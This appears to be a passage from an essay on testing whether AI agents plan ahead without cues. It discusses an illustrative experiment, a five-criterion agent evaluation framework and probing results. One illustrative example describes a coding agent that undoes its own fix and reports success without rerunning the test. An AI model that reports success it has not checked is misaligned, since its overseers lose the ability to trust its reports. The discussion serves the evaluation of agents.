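The effect of the cue is the difference between the top two rows, which is 92 − 74 = 18 points with related work and 88 − 36 = 52 points with unrelated work. The effect is therefore 34 points larger when the work is unrelated, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 49 points.

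The three views predict different patterns:

- On the prompt-bound view, deleting the note should hurt most during unrelated work, because related work supplies another cue. With neither cue, the agent should do no better than one that was never told.
- On the internal view, deleting the note should make little difference in either column, because the model still represents Monday's instruction and acts on it.
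- On the whole-system view, deleting the note should hurt about equally in both columns, because the plan depends on the written record. The logs should also show the agent opening its notes before it saves the key.

The invented results fit the prompt-bound view best, but not completely. When the note was deleted and the work was unrelated, agents told on Monday still saved the right key 16 points more often than agents never told. If real results looked like this, the old instruction would have some influence even when nothing recent referred to it.

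The experimenter would have to keep the rest of the agent the same. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that tool access, memory and system instructions can each change an AI system's apparent psychology. Results for one model also might not hold for another. Similarly, Canada jays didn't reproduce the scrub-jays' breakfast result, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*.

Zhang and colleagues have run a partial version of this design with GPT-4.1, an older model. In the tasks about tracking changes, the model gave every warning when the user had asked to be warned. When the final message contained an unrelated request, it gave only 60.2% of the warnings, still far more than the 25.0% it gave when the user had not asked for them. Their experiment had no later reminder to delete, but the to-do list and periodic nudges that Liu and Gabriel used in PM-Bench could serve that purpose.

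### Doing without the word "detached"

Researchers could report the percentages from such a test without saying whether the agent's planning was "detached". This deflationary position has some practical advantages. Researchers who disagree about whether a sentence from Monday counts as a cue can still agree that deleting the note lowered the score by 52 points, and an engineer deciding whether to add a reminder needs only that number.

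Bei and colleagues describe their memory system as a functional approximation of prospective remembering and do not claim that it works the way human memory does. The Asterisk essay cites a warning by Shevlin and Halina that words such as "motivation" and "understanding" can mislead if people draw conclusions that hold only for human minds.

A test designed for people may measure something different in a model. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains that a psychological test assumes that answers to certain questions correlate. The paper notes that models' answers can correlate differently, in which case the total score predicts less about their behaviour.

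Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, offer a more general set of measures. They propose scoring each agent from 0 to 1 on five criteria and reporting the scores separately. To obtain them, an experimenter runs a task, changes one thing and runs it again:

| Criterion | What it measures | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Responding to relevant changes and ignoring irrelevant ones | The wording, history or setting of the task |
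| Temporal continuity | Keeping a consistent picture of things over a long run | The distance between a fact and its use, or the length of the session; contradictory facts may also appear |
| Multimodal coordination | Combining several sources or tools | Which sources and tools are available |
| Adaptive interaction | Changing strategy after feedback | Errors in the tools' output |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Judging and controlling its own work | The difficulty of the task, including some impossible ones |

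Context sensitivity needs two scores, because an agent that ignored everything would be perfectly stable under irrelevant changes.

Upreti and colleagues published the framework in October 2026 without experimental results, and the profiles they give for typical agents are illustrations. They expect agents with the same overall success rate to have different profiles, and they expect these differences to predict how the agents fail in real use. They also acknowledge that the criteria overlap. In their example, a coding agent corrects a comparison in a program, later undoes the correction, and reports success without running the test again. That one run lowers the agent's scores for context sensitivity, temporal continuity and adaptive interaction.

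The first two criteria are the most relevant to detachment because they cover context independence and consistency over time. None of the five measures whether an agent prepares for a need that conflicts with its current task, or raises a matter that nobody has mentioned. An agent could do well on all of them while relying on cues throughout. Researchers testing for detachment would have to add measures, and would need the animal criteria, or similar ones, to choose them.

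The history of psychology gives another reason to be careful about dropping the word. Behaviourists stopped talking about mental states to avoid mistakes like the one about Clever Hans. According to the Asterisk essay, their narrow experiments made complicated behaviour hard to notice and harder to explain. Researchers who recorded only saved keys might likewise never look for an agent that interrupts its work to check what else is about to expire.

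Behavioural measures also don't show how an agent produced its behaviour. Sion separates three claims: that a model's activations contain information about a possible future, that the model constructs or updates that information, and that the information affects its choice. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, and an agent could save the right key out of habit even if all three were false.

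In the main experiment, Sion used a probe to try to read the middle stop on the unchosen route from Gemma 4 31B's activations just before the model answered. Each test used a pair of related puzzles, and the probe had to be right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. A simpler method that used features of the puzzle text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

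Sion then built pairs of puzzles in which the model's choice and the probe's information about the possible answers stayed the same, but the correct answer changed. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Sion leaves open the possibility that the model represented something about the other route, because a different probe might have detected it.

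For comparing agents or deciding how to use them, separate measures are clearer than an overall judgment of whether an agent's thought is detached, and researchers can already collect them. The term "detached" is still useful for a claim about what a model represents when nothing recent prompts that representation. To support that claim, researchers would also have to show that changing the representation changes which key the agent saves.
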